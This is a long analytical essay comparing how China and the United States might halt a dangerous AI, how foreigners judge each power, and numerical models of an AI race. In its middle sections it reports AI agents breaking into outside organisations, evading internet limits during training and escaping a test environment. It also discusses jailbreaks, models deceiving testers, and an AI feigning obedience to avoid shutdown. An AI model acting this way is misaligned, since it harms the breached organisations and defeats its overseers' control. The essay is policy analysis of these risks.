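The idea came from Victor Shih, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego. In Patel's May 2025 podcast interview, *Xi Jinping’s paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics*, Shih described a Davos speech by Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier he expected to be in charge of advanced AI. Shih paraphrased Ding as saying that China should invest in AI but could not go all out before it knew what the brakes were.

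Shih thinks China's leaders want to be able to stop everything because they fear that somebody, abroad or inside the party, will use AI to take power from them. He expected the party to place people in every government agency and company that uses advanced AI, with the authority to stop it. He was "all but certain" that somebody at DeepSeek could already shut down its AI, because every major Chinese internet company has a team that can do this.

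The essayist extended this to an AI that acts for itself. Amodei has described powerful AI as a country of geniuses in a data centre, and a party that tolerates no rivals might see it as an invader. By this argument, the party wouldn't need to care about humanity to act, and people with a lower opinion of its motives have more reason to trust it on this one danger.

The party's leaders also accept slower growth, and even deaths, to avoid losing power over banks or scientists, according to Shih. He says the central government in effect ended the land market in 2022, even though local governments depended on land sales for money.

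But his example of what would make someone shut a system down is an AI that spreads material about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, faster than censors can remove it. That kind of disobedience is easy to see, but an AI planning to escape would have every reason to write what the censors like. Staff used to switching systems off would help only if they knew when to do it.

The party might also see AI as a servant. One reader of the essay suggested AI could enforce party loyalty better than people can. A leader who believed this would give an apparently loyal system more to do. This is how China's AI comes to betray the party in *AI 2027*. Shih himself says Xi wants to win the competition with the United States. After DeepSeek became famous, Xi met its founder and other business leaders and told them to speed up. The party's fear of rivals therefore gives us good reason to expect it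 to stop an AI that openly defies it, but much less reason to expect it to suspect one that seems obedient.

### Chips, courts and investment

The essayist saw China's refusal of Nvidia's H200 chips as one sign that it was already willing to slow down. The Trump administration had agreed to let Chinese companies buy the chips. Chinese laboratories are short of computing power, so a government that put winning above everything else would presumably have accepted them.

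Two other explanations for China turning down Nvidia's H200 chips have nothing to do with losing control of AI. Trump said in May that China had refused them because "they want to develop their own", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump says China is blocking Nvidia H200 purchases despite US approval*. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* says Beijing reportedly feared hidden vulnerabilities, because the chips have to pass through American territory on the way.

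Beijing has since let in some of the chips, approving the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). By early November several large internet companies had about 10,000 each, and another 600,000 were in Hong Kong without import approval, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). On 17 November Nvidia said it was no longer shipping H200s to China but did not explain why, according to Financial Express's *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*.

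Chinese officials reportedly told companies in July that they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models, but should prefer Chinese chips for running them. A government worried about an AI escaping would probably be most careful about training, because that is where new capabilities come from, but Beijing reserved its best foreign chips for training. Whatever the motive, the limits still slow Chinese laboratories down, but only until Huawei can make enough chips.

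The essayist's other sign was a series of court rulings that protect workers. Xinhua's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* describes the best-known one, from Hangzhou. A technology company gave the work of Zhou, a quality supervisor, to AI and offered him a lower post at 15,000 yuan a month instead of 25,000. When he refused, it dismissed him with 311,695 yuan in compensation, and he asked for more. The court held that adopting AI was not the kind of "major change" in circumstances that lets an employer end a contract, and that the lower post was not a reasonable offer. An arbitration panel in Beijing had reached a similar decision about a map data collector, and a court in Guangzhou sided with a graphic designer this summer, according to Pak (2026), in *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI but employees remain anxious*.

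These rulings may somewhat reduce AI companies' revenue, as the essayist argued, because a business that has to keep its workers saves little by buying AI. But Zhou's case was about how much a company owes a worker it replaces, and the company remained free to use the AI. China's leaders are also pressing companies to adopt the technology, and Chinese firms are doing so on a far larger scale than American ones, according to BTPM (2026), a public broadcaster in New York State. In The Star's *China wants AI to flourish, but not at the expense of jobs* (2026), an American researcher likewise describes China as pushing AI into the economy while looking for ways to protect employees. This caution is about unemployment and unrest, and a laboratory could obey every one of these rulings while training a system nobody can control.

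The investment figures are the weakest evidence. Private investors put $12.4 billion into AI in China in 2025 and $285.9 billion in the United States, about 23 times as much. Adding $56 billion, the highest estimate the essayist found for Chinese government funding, would bring the Chinese total to a little under a quarter of American private investment alone. But a country can invest less because it has less to invest or expects lower returns. According to Anthropic, Chinese laboratories lack the revenue and capital to keep up. Shih adds that state banks lend to strategic industries, even unprofitable ones, and that local governments put borrowed money into start-ups, so figures for private investment leave out much of what China spends.

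The chips and the court rulings support the essayist's more modest claim that China will accept some delay for the sake of other goals. That is different from stopping because an AI looks dangerous. In an older forum discussion, a commenter who had spent almost a decade in China argued that Beijing gives up nothing by showing restraint while it is behind, and that its leaders would talk very differently if they were close to AGI.

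### How carefully the laboratories test

A government can stop a dangerous AI only if someone has discovered the danger, which depends largely on testing. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. It also cites an American government test that used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get past a model's safeguards. DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

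The second result is only indirect evidence about escape, because a jailbroken model is still under someone's control, even if it's the wrong person's. But it does suggest that DeepSeek had put much less work into controlling how its model behaves.

Newer results support this. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 (3.6 percent), and only nine had results by the day of release, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The percentage probably exaggerates the problem, because SemiAnalysis did not count a main model's results towards its other sizes and versions, as Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains, and companies may test without publishing. SemiAnalysis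 also gave no American figure for comparison. It also found, more seriously, that no major Chinese developer had published tests of a leading text model that covered cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of control. Leading American companies have published safety reports for some of their major models.

American AI companies handle safety better than Chinese ones, but not well. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, graded eight companies on safety. The three Chinese companies got a D or D-minus, and none of the others got more than a C, according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*. Every company did very badly on plans for controlling superintelligence, the part of the assessment most relevant to an AI escaping control.

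The essayist accepted that American laboratories take more care over safety, but saw no compelling evidence that Chinese models were less safe in practice. The essayist also found no support for the theory that censorship makes Chinese models better at deception by training them to avoid the truth about political subjects. In one recent comparison, the Chinese model GLM-5 had the lowest deception rate, 14.5 percent, while two American models scored 47 and 59 percent. This is evidence against the censorship theory, but it is weak evidence about the leading laboratories, because both American models were open-weight systems from OpenAI, which keeps its best models closed.

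On 14 September, Chinese officials published a new version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee drew up under the internet regulator. It warns that models may acquire permissions or resources without authorisation, deceive the people testing them and hide what they can do, and it calls for AI to stay under human control. This is good evidence that officials are thinking about AI escaping control. But according to SemiAnalysis, the framework imposes no binding duties based on how capable a model is. China's binding rules mostly cover applications and their effects on users. They also require companies to label AI-generated content and report incidents, which the Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought made Chinese companies more accountable than Western ones in some respects.

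Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* reports that its researchers needed about five minutes to get instructions for making anthrax and explosives from Chinese chatbots, using a trick that OpenAI had blocked long before. The most likely explanation for this failure in such a heavily regulated industry is that Chinese regulators have mostly looked for other things, above all political content. If so, they could change what they look for, and the party can probably make companies comply faster than Congress can pass a law.

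Open-weight release is a harder problem for Shih's argument. His brake works on a model that runs on a company's own servers, but many of China's best models are open-weight, so people worldwide have copies that Beijing cannot switch off. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* criticised DeepSeek for releasing V3.2 this way without first publishing any safety tests, because nobody can take such a model back. V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, but a later model might be. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have begun to keep their best models to themselves, which would make the brake more useful.

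### The American escapes and pauses

The essayist saw no sign that American companies would slow down. They had ignored a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month halt, and early in 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge not to train models without adequate safeguards. This part of the essay was out of date within three months.

In July OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible, according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Meta had a similar breach, The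 Straits Times reported in *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026). In September Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal.

OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company stopped external cyber tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks. On 20 September another OpenAI agent got round limits on its internet access during training. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training of its most capable models and any use of them with tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves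 new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the company had also dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October.

The government did much less. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI, Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). Trump said on 26 September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to September reports by CBS News and the Associated Press. The voluntary White House accord followed three days later.

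So the Americans who stopped were company executives, and nobody ordered them to. They accepted real commercial costs, though the essayist had given them little credit for being willing to. But each company decided for itself how long to stop, and OpenAI's September incident came about three weeks after it had resumed its largest run. The companies also paused after an AI had escaped, and if a much more capable system escaped, there might be nobody left who could call a pause.

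There is no public case from China comparable to these. Colville writes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that Chinese laboratories' technical papers describe agents that exploited network access and sometimes crashed internal systems, but none that broke into an outside organisation. Chinese models may be less able to do so. In British and American government tests, Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest models succeeded in six or seven, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. However, an American security firm reported in August that Kimi K3 had got out of a British government test environment. Chinese companies may also have had incidents they did not disclose.

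### How bad news travels

Chinese rules from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. The United States has no comprehensive federal law requiring public disclosure either, though OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed theirs. Many Chinese laboratories have no whistleblower policy, and the state controls other ways for such information to reach the public. Z.ai, a Chinese laboratory, kept a public list of software vulnerabilities that its model had found, but later removed it and said it would publish future findings through state databases.

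A worried engineer in China would therefore have to warn the party rather than the public. The essayist thought this could work if the party really wanted to know, but cited Chernobyl, where Soviet officials had reason to ignore problems or patch them over. Shih says that experts regularly brief China's top leaders, who ask them unscripted questions. But he also says that almost nobody dares to disagree with Xi in the committees that now make most decisions, and that Xi purges senior officials who seem slow to carry out his policies. If Xi has called for faster progress, an official who tries to halt a leading project takes a considerable personal risk.

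In a more open system, people outside the company can raise the alarm. Hugging Face made the July attack public before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. The foreign press can sometimes do the same for Chinese companies. Mindgard, an AI security testing firm, warned Moonshot on 27 July that it had got past the safeguards on two Kimi models. According to Cumhuriyet's *Yapay zekada 'güvenlik skandalı'*, Mindgard wrote again about a week later and published its findings on 12 September, but says Moonshot got in touch only after the BBC asked for comment. Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* reports that Moonshot then opened an internal review and said it welcomed outside testing.

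Publicity does not guarantee action, though. The essayist noted that polls showed Americans were sceptical of AI, yet Congress had not passed any of the bills that might have made it much safer. China's Party leaders would not need a legislative majority to act on a credible warning.

A rough calculation shows how these differences could offset each other:

P(stopped in time) = P(a warning reaches someone with authority) × P(that person stops the AI)

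Suppose a warning has a 30 percent chance of reaching the country's leaders in China and a 60 percent chance in the United States. Once warned, Chinese leaders act 90 percent of the time and American leaders 50 percent. The chance of stopping the AI is then 27 percent in China and 30 percent in the United States. These numbers are invented, but they show that Beijing could be much more willing to act and still do no better, because its leaders would hear about fewer problems. If warnings got through as often in China as in the United States, China's chance of stopping the AI would be 54 percent.

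The American advantage in this example depends on someone noticing a problem. A free press can expose a company that hides an incident, but it helps much less if the AI has fooled the company too. Neither country would be likely to get a warning about an AI that good at deception, so Beijing's greater readiness to act would count for more in the comparison, though Beijing would rarely get the chance to use it.

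## How the choice looks to people in neither country

About four in five people live in neither the United States nor China. One reply in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* complained that people who call a Chinese AI worse seldom say whom it would be worse for. Most Americans can answer easily, because they would at least be entitled to vote if the United States won. Kenyans and Peruvians would be foreigners whichever country won, so they need to know how each treats people it isn't accountable to.

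### What freedom at home tells a foreigner

How a government treats its own citizens is some evidence of how it would treat others. Journalists in a free country can expose what its army does abroad, and voters can tire of a war. A commenter in the same discussion added that people from almost every nation have settled in the United States and still feel warmly about the countries they left, whereas China is overwhelmingly Han Chinese.

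But this evidence is indirect. In the 1930s Britain was a democracy, yet it ruled India, whose people could not vote for the parliament in London. Xinjiang is indirect evidence too, because the party already governed the people it detained there. The same commenter wondered whether a Chinese superintelligence might kill everyone who is not Han, but nothing in China's conduct abroad supports such an extreme prediction.

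The American prison at Guantánamo Bay in Cuba shows that an independent court can help foreigners, but also that the help can come late. The government began holding foreign terrorism suspects there in 2002, partly because it expected American courts to have no power over the base. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that the prisoners could challenge their detention, but some of them had already waited six years.

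Another reader thought Americans regard democracy as right for everybody, while a Chinese AI might consider Chinese ideas right for China and let other countries keep their own. This reader preferred American values, but feared that a power that believes its values are right for everybody was more likely to try to rule the world. How much that should worry a foreigner depends on where they live. A Norwegian might want both powers to stay away, but an Afghan woman living under the Taliban might prefer one that interferes.

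### The two records abroad

The United States has used force abroad far more often than China, so its military has been a much greater danger to people who live far from both countries. It invaded Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 2003, and in early 2026 it and Israel launched a war against Iran (Michigan Public, 2026). China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, although its soldiers killed 20 Indians in a border clash in 2020.

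Defenders of the American record point to the people its army has protected, such as the South Koreans in 1950 and the Kuwaitis in 1991. That defence does not cover the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the US government justified with false claims about weapons of mass destruction. The Chinese government attributes its restraint to a principle of not interfering in other countries' affairs. Sceptics reply that until recently China could not have fought a large war far from home.

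It would help people outside both countries to know how each behaves when it is much stronger than everyone else. During its four-year atomic monopoly, the United States used its position to rebuild West Germany and Japan instead of conquering more territory. A few years later, though, it helped overthrow the governments of Iran and Guatemala. China has never had that kind of global lead, so the nearest evidence is its treatment of weaker neighbours. It claims Taiwan and refuses to rule out taking it by force. It also claims most of the South China Sea, even though an international tribunal found in 2016 that its claim to historic rights there had no legal basis. China says that Taiwan is an internal matter and that the tribunal had no jurisdiction. The contrast with the United States is weaker than it used to be, because in January 2025 Trump would not rule out using force to acquire Greenland,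 which belongs to Denmark, a NATO ally.

The United States has defence treaties with about fifty countries, and China has one, with North Korea. Most American allies joined willingly and get real protection. One commenter wrote in 2025 that people used to expect the United States to support its allies even if it became vastly more powerful, as it had early in the Cold War, but that this was "no longer obvious". In January 2026 the United States withdrew from 66 international organisations.

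Both countries also punish foreigners economically. The United States can cut people off from banks that deal in dollars, and in 2025 it sanctioned judges of the International Criminal Court and a United Nations human rights expert. American officials usually defend sanctions as an alternative to war, and they accused the court of overstepping its authority. China more often restricts trade without calling it a sanction. After Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19 in 2020, China put heavy tariffs on its barley and wine, officially because Australian producers were selling below a fair price. AI could make such punishment much more precise by letting a government read every payment and public post and sanction individual critics anywhere in the world.

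The American record on aid was much better than China's for a long time. The United States gave more than any other country, and it estimates that its HIV programme has saved about 25 million lives. The Trump administration closed the main aid agency in 2025, arguing that it wasted money and did not serve American interests. China mostly lends, and it has financed railways, ports and power stations that few others would pay for, though some borrowers have struggled to repay.

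Chinese companies also sell cameras, facial recognition and policing systems to governments around the world. The companies say these products reduce crime and that the buyer decides how to use them. American companies export surveillance technology too, and American intelligence agencies have spied on the leaders of allied countries. The exports endanger foreigners by strengthening their own governments, while the spying endangers them by strengthening the American government.

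### Who would share the wealth

Some people in the 2025 discussion cared more about who would share the proceeds of AI than about free speech. One of them thought fair distribution was "at least 100x more important" and expected the CCP to do it better. They argued that for about fifty years the gains from American productivity had gone to the very rich while workers' wages stagnated, and that AI would continue the trend.

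China's leader, Xi Jinping, has at least made sharing wealth an official aim. In an August 2021 speech, *Making Solid Progress Toward Common Prosperity* (Xi, 2022), he promised prosperity for everyone, not just a minority. He wanted to tax high incomes more effectively, improve pensions and medical insurance, and narrow income gaps to an "appropriate range" by mid-century. Good Authority's *Xi Jinping wants common prosperity in China* observes that the speech contained little anti-capitalism, and that hurting billionaires would not by itself change how wealth is distributed.

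Xi also warned against "the idleness-breeding trap of welfarism". China Daily (2021) explained that common prosperity did not mean a welfare state, because the authorities believed dependence on welfare made people lazy. This matters a great deal if AI takes most jobs, since welfare might then be many people's only income. A commenter suggested that Beijing might relax once AI had made it rich enough to afford more. But Xi applied the warning to a future in which China had "more substantial financial resources", which is evidence against this. Still, idleness is a problem mainly when an economy needs workers, so he or a successor could drop the objection once China's economy no longer needed them.

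Xi's reasons for sharing wealth may be a bigger problem. He said that better-paid and better-educated people would raise productivity, that inequality had caused social division in other countries, and that common prosperity would strengthen the party's long-term rule. AI could weaken all three reasons, because the party would no longer need skilled workers, or contented citizens if policing were automated.

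An American government could stop needing workers in the same way, but its citizens could vote for redistribution. That is an imperfect guarantee, though a better one than a leader's promise. One commenter expected American politics to change very quickly if AI upended people's finances, perhaps leading to a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. This is a guess about voters who have so far accepted more inequality than those in most rich countries, and voting protects people only if elections still decide who governs.

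Neither guarantee covers foreigners. Xi spoke of prosperity for China's 1.4 billion people, and American voters would presumably vote for payments to Americans. If each winner shared its wealth only with its own citizens, a Chinese victory would benefit about four times as many people as an American one. Someone who counted everybody equally would therefore have a reason to prefer China on this point, if the Chinese government did share its wealth.

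If AI made sharing wealth as cheap as Astral Codex Ten expects, people in other countries could benefit too. If the winner's economy grew to a hundred times the size of today's world economy, 1 percent of it would equal everything the world now produces. But the winner would have to want to share. Both countries now have a reason to seek other countries' support, and China's free open-weight models help it do so, but a country with a decisive advantage would no longer need that support.

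### What people abroad think

The polling company Gallup asks people around the world whether they approve of the leadership of the major powers. *China Edges Past U.S. in Global Approval Ratings*, by Ray, Vigers and Ritter, reports that in 2025, across more than 130 countries, a median of 36 percent approved of China's leadership and 31 percent approved of America's. A year earlier the United States had led by 39 percent to 32. China's lead is its largest in nearly twenty years. Approval of American leadership fell most sharply among American allies, with a drop of 39 points in Germany. Gallup finished its interviews before the war with Iran.

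Neither China nor the United States is popular abroad. In 45 percent of the countries surveyed, more people disapproved than approved of each. The median net approval (approval minus disapproval) was −1 for China and −15 for the United States.

*People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (Schulman, Silver and colleagues, 2026) reported similar results from a later survey of 42,151 people in 36 countries, conducted between February and May 2026. In most of those countries, people viewed China more favourably than the United States, and in only six did they prefer the United States. Yet a median of 39 percent said the American government respected its own people's freedoms, compared with 26 percent for China. Many people seem to give domestic freedom limited weight when they judge a foreign power, and may think more about how it treats other countries. In 17 middle-income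 countries, a median of 75 percent said the United States interfered abroad a great deal or a fair amount, and 45 percent said this of China.

The six countries that preferred the United States included India, Japan and the Philippines, which all have territorial disputes with China. Canada and Mexico, which border the United States, preferred China. People may be warier of whichever great power is closer, though Malaysia is one exception. It also has a maritime dispute with China, but 75 percent of Malaysians viewed China favourably and only 19 percent viewed the United States favourably. If AI let the winner act anywhere easily, distance would no longer protect anyone, and a Peruvian might learn more from the experience of Filipinos and Canadians than from Peru's.

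Questions about AI itself produced a different order. In Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), a median of 37 percent across 25 countries trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 27 percent for China and 53 percent for the European Union. These answers partly reflect how people feel about each power in general. In Turkey, 57 percent of people with a favourable view of the United States trusted it on AI, but only 12 percent of those with an unfavourable view did. Trust in the United States on AI may therefore have fallen since the survey.

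In June 2026 the consultancy Public First published a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Respondents trusted AI models from their own country most, followed by Japan's, with America's just behind, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*. Chinese models attracted both strong trust and strong distrust. The poll did not measure whether people would trust a country's government with a superintelligence, which is very different from trusting its chatbot.

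Approval ratings can show whether people abroad would willingly accept a country's leadership. They are good evidence against the claim that the world wants the United States in charge. They are much weaker evidence about which outcome would be better, because people are judging present leaders who still face rivals. Approval of American leadership reached 49 percent in 2009 under Barack Obama and fell to 30 percent in Trump's first term, under the same constitution. Someone who prefers the United States because it can replace its leaders could accept all these figures without changing their mind. People also judge by what they have heard, and many know far more about one country's abuses than the other's.

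### Favouring one's own country

In June 2026, 43 percent of Americans told Pew Research Center that it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. Many would say that it is their country and that this is reason enough. Most people think they owe more to their families and fellow citizens than to strangers, and they expect their government to put its own citizens first. Americans also have a vote to lose, because a Chinese winner would not give them one. Citizens of American allies can make a weaker version of the same argument if they expect the United States to treat them better than China would.

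A Chinese citizen can reason the same way and reach the opposite conclusion. Loyalty can explain why each citizen supports their own country, but it can't show which victory would be better overall. Loyalty also has limits. Parents may pay for a tutor to help their child pass an exam, but they may not fix the results, and trying to gain permanent power over everyone else is much closer to fixing the results.

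Loyalty can also distort how people judge the facts. An American might dismiss Iraq as a mistake but treat Xinjiang as proof of what China is really like, and a Chinese nationalist might do the reverse. One way to correct for this is to swap the countries' names and see whether the argument still seems convincing.

A stricter test adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose for their society if they did not know their place in it. Suppose someone had to choose the winner without knowing where they would be born. They would have about a 96 percent chance of being a foreigner if the United States won, and about an 83 percent chance if China won. The winner's treatment of foreigners would therefore matter far more to them than the rights it gave its own citizens.

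An American who wants the United States to win because they live there has a reason that a Peruvian does not share. To persuade the Peruvian, the American would have to offer something like rights that foreigners could enforce or a share in controlling the technology. Americans do not have to find reasons that foreigners share every time they vote or choose a job.

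## A numerical model of racing China

Someone who wants the United States to win still has to decide whether it should race. Racing could raise the chance of an American win, but also the chance that nobody controls the winning AI. niplav (2024) tried to weigh these effects with numbers in *An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing*, posted on LessWrong that July. The post is a dialogue between Abdullah, who wants to pause AI development, and Benjamin, who fears China. Abdullah does the calculation to prove his point, but the result slightly favours racing, the opposite of what niplav had expected.

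### The estimates and the result

A Monte Carlo analysis draws each uncertain quantity at random from a range of plausible values, calculates the result, and repeats this many thousands of times. niplav chose ranges for when each country would build transformative AI, how likely that AI was to cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or some other loss of humanity's future potential), and how good the future would be if it did not. On the scale used for value, extinction is 0 and a future in which an international project builds the AI without time pressure is 1. The table below gives the average of each range, and its last column is the chance of avoiding catastrophe multiplied by the value of the future.

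| Who builds transformative AI first | Chance of catastrophe | Value without catastrophe | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, after a race | 10% | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| China, after a race | 20% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| China, with the United States not racing | 15% | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| An international project | 2% | 1.00 | 0.98 |

If the United States races, either country may win, and the average over all the simulated races was 0.754. If it does not race, China builds the AI alone, about four years later than it would in a race, and the average was 0.722. Racing was therefore better in the model, by about 0.03.

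niplav also tried a third option, in which the United States tries to persuade China to join an international project and China builds the AI alone if that fails. With a 10 percent chance of success this was worth 0.748, just less than racing, and with a 20 percent chance it was worth 0.774. niplav concluded that persuasion was better if it had at least a 20 percent chance, but the same averages imply that 13 percent would be enough.

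The value of 0.8 for a Chinese win is high. niplav thought daily life in China was not that bad for an average citizen, and expected nearly all governments to do poorly at what matters most in the very long run. The post calls the persecution of the Uyghurs a glaring exception to China's record but does not put a number on it. It also says that the People's Republic has not started any wars, but China invaded Vietnam in 1979.

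Another reason was that niplav saw a 35 percent chance that the people in charge of an American AI would ignore the public and take all power for themselves. That is hard to reconcile with valuing an American win at 0.95. If a win that stays democratic is worth 1, a seizure of power must be worth about 0.86, almost as much, to give an average of 0.95. If a seizure is worth 0.3 instead, the value of an American win falls to about 0.76 and racing becomes the worse option. But someone who thinks that badly of unchecked power would probably give a Chinese win a lower value too.

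### What the result depends on

An advantage of 0.03 is easy to reverse. If the chance of catastrophe when China builds the AI alone were 11 percent instead of 15, racing would no longer be better. One reader thought that chance was lower than the 10 percent niplav gave for catastrophe after an American win in a race, since the reader considered racing very bad for safety.

niplav had picked these probabilities to suit a typical reader and was personally much more pessimistic, with an overall estimate of about 60 percent, mostly from races, and 45 percent without a race. If racing carries a 60 percent risk whoever wins, and everything else stays the same, racing is worth about 0.35 and not racing about 0.47. The author's own beliefs therefore seem to contradict the title of the post.

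Several readers objected to the assumption that China is certain to win if the United States does not race. A commenter on *An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing* wrote that most people who call for a pause do not want to cede the race to China, and many would lift the pause if China refused to cooperate. A slower United States might still win, and on niplav's figures a one-in-four chance of winning would cancel the advantage of racing, even if going slower made its AI no safer.

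Another correction favours racing. niplav assumed that China was only about a year behind, but drew the two countries' dates independently from ranges spanning decades, so the United States won only about 53 percent of the simulated races, judging by the averages. A reader suggested getting the Chinese date by adding about a year, give or take a year, to the American one. The United States would then win about five races in six, and racing would be worth about 0.82. niplav later linked the dates and reported no perceptible change, which is surprising if American wins became that much more common.

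Another reader argued that a country with a substantial lead should use it to reduce risks instead of going as fast as possible. niplav agreed that a wider American lead and an earlier arrival of the technology could reverse the answer. But in the current model, a wider lead only makes racing look better, because China still gets the technology if the United States doesn't race. The answer can reverse only if the United States can slow down and still stay ahead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives a reason to think it can. By that essay's simplest measure, the United States has ten times as much computing power as China.

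One critic thought the many arbitrary guesses showed that a numerical approach was futile, and that niplav could simply have ranked the outcomes. niplav answered that a decision requires probabilities as well as values. That is true, but some philosophers doubt that outcomes like these can have exact values. The inputs are also out of date. niplav's median date for an American transformative AI was 2037, whereas Anthropic now expects one by 2028. The post is still a useful example of how to set out the problem, but its result is no longer a current estimate.

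### When each side reacts to the other

The omission niplav most regretted was game theory, the study of choices that depend on what others choose. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country gains by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had gone slowly.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, accept that advocates of racing see the situation this way, but deny that racing is in either country's interest. They argue that it makes the opponent more likely to race and that its benefits may be smaller than they look. Countries also make these choices repeatedly, so one that races now may lose its rival's restraint later. That risk can keep both restrained, but only if, in every round, both think another round is likely enough for the loss to outweigh the gain from racing. One of niplav's readers, who supports an international project,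 added that China would have no incentive to work toward cooperation if it knew the United States would never compete in response. Threatening to race if the other side does can therefore help bring about an agreement, but racing regardless removes the other side's reason to make one.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) provides some of the mathematics that niplav lacked. It models two companies, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might apply to the United States and China. Each company continually chooses how fast to develop AI, and safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of the top speed. If the leading company's AI gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each company's profits grow at a rate α with its own progress and shrink at a smaller rate β with its rival's.

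If both race, their profits therefore grow at α − β. If both keep level with safety research, profits grow at only g(α − β), but there is no risk. When the companies start level with each other and with safety research, both do better by keeping to the safe pace if:

effective rate of disaster ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The effective rate is the constant risk that would do as much harm as the actual risk, which can grow during the race. The right-hand side is the extra growth from racing. For example, suppose profits grow by 10 percent a year when both companies race, and safety research moves at half the top speed. Racing then adds 5 percentage points of growth a year, so both companies would do better at the safe pace if the annual risk of disaster were above about 5 percent.

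Both companies may prefer the safe pace and still fail to keep to it. Fudenberg and Koh find that when risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome, meaning the only one in which neither company could do better by changing course alone. When risk is intermediate, racing and restraint are both stable, so each company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. When risk is high, only restraint is stable, because a company would rather stop than add to a danger that threatens its own profits.

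This result is more hopeful than the prisoner's dilemma, but the model assumes that the companies know how large the risk is and can see each other's progress. A government that thinks the risk is small will act accordingly. If companies can hide their newest systems for a while, restraint is harder to sustain, because a company that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. American laboratories already keep their best models in-house for months.

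### A smaller example

niplav's model has so many inputs that it is hard to see why racing wins. A simpler example, with invented numbers, makes the trade-off clearer. An American win is worth 1, a Chinese win is worth v, and loss of control is worth 0. If the United States does not race, there is a 20 percent chance of losing control, and it wins 70 percent of the remaining cases. If it races, the chance of losing control is 30 percent, and it wins 90 percent of the rest.

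Racing: 0.7 × (0.9 + 0.1v) = 0.63 + 0.07v

Not racing: 0.8 × (0.7 + 0.3v) = 0.56 + 0.24v

Racing is better only if v, the value of a Chinese win, is below about 0.41. Someone who values a Chinese win at 0.6 clearly prefers an American win but should still oppose racing, because racing is worth 0.67 to them and not racing is worth 0.70.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* describes an earlier model of AI races that has a measure similar to v. The model sets disaster at 0 and uses "enmity" to measure how a competitor compares a rival's win with disaster. Greater enmity corresponds to a v closer to 0, which makes racing look better. But even complete enmity does not always justify a race. If racing raised the risk of losing control to 40 percent instead of 30, someone who thought a Chinese win was as bad as losing control would value racing at 0.54 and not racing at 0.56.

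Now suppose that 40 percent of American wins end with a few people seizing power, by one of the routes that Forethought describes, and that this outcome is worth 0.3, the same as a Chinese win. The value of an American win falls from 1 to 0.72 (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.3). Racing was better before this change, at 0.651 against 0.632, but is now very slightly worse, at 0.4746 against 0.4752. An American win is still worth more than twice as much as a Chinese one, but that no longer makes up for the greater danger of losing control when racing.

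The difference between 0.4746 and 0.4752 is far too small to matter by itself. Whether to race depends on how much worse a Chinese win is than an American one. With these probabilities, racing makes sense only if a Chinese win is worth less than about 41 percent of an American win. A person can therefore be quite sure that an American win would be better and still think racing is a mistake, if they value a Chinese win above that threshold.

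An advocate of racing would probably dispute the 70 percent. If the United States would win only 40 percent of the time without racing, then racing is better whenever v is below about 0.76, as it is for most people who prefer an American win. Much of the argument over racing is about how far the United States would fall behind if it slowed down, a question that has little to do with which government is better.

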